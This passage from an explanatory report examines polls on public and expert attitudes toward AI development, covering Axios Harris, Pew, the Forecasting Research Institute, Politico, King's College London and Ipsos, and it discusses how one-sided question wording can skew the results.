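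Other organizations also ask one-sided questions. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors. Few people will choose an answer that mentions errors, and the two shares add up to 100%, leaving nobody undecided. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* included a better argument for speed, the need to stay ahead of countries like China, but 8 in 10 voters still preferred a careful approach.

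Pollsters could measure these effects by giving different wordings to random halves of the same sample. If support for preventing superintelligence fell from 63% to 40% when the question also mentioned possible cures, the 63% figure would be a poor guide to how people would vote. Politicians would have good reason to take that figure seriously if support fell only to 58%.

### Experts and the public

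Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. In April 2025, Pew published a comparison of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The two groups differed less about regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

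The Forecasting Research Institute also found a gap between experts and the public in spring 2026, but it was much smaller. In its survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have positive effects over 20 years. The experts' answers almost match those of Pew's experts, so the two surveys differ mainly in the public's answers. People who agree to fill in long surveys about forecasting may be unusually interested in technology, and the two organizations may also have offered different answer choices.

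The institute's public sample was less hopeful than the experts, even though it expected slower progress and a smaller effect on society by 2040. This is evidence against the idea that people dislike AI because they overestimate it. Among experts, 58.3% thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. About two-thirds of both groups expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Although experts understand the systems better, other people may have a clearer idea of what it is like to lose work to them.

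### Opinion outside the United States

Politico's September survey covered 12,407 people in six countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 50.8% of respondents in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany see risks in uncontrolled AI development. But the American figure matches the share who wanted a pause, so the others probably refer to a pause as well. In Spain, the least worried of the six, 39.8% wanted development to continue.

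British opinion resembles American opinion in other ways. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

People in China seem far more favourable to AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and some respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The question was also about products people can use now, and someone who likes those could still want governments to prevent superintelligence.
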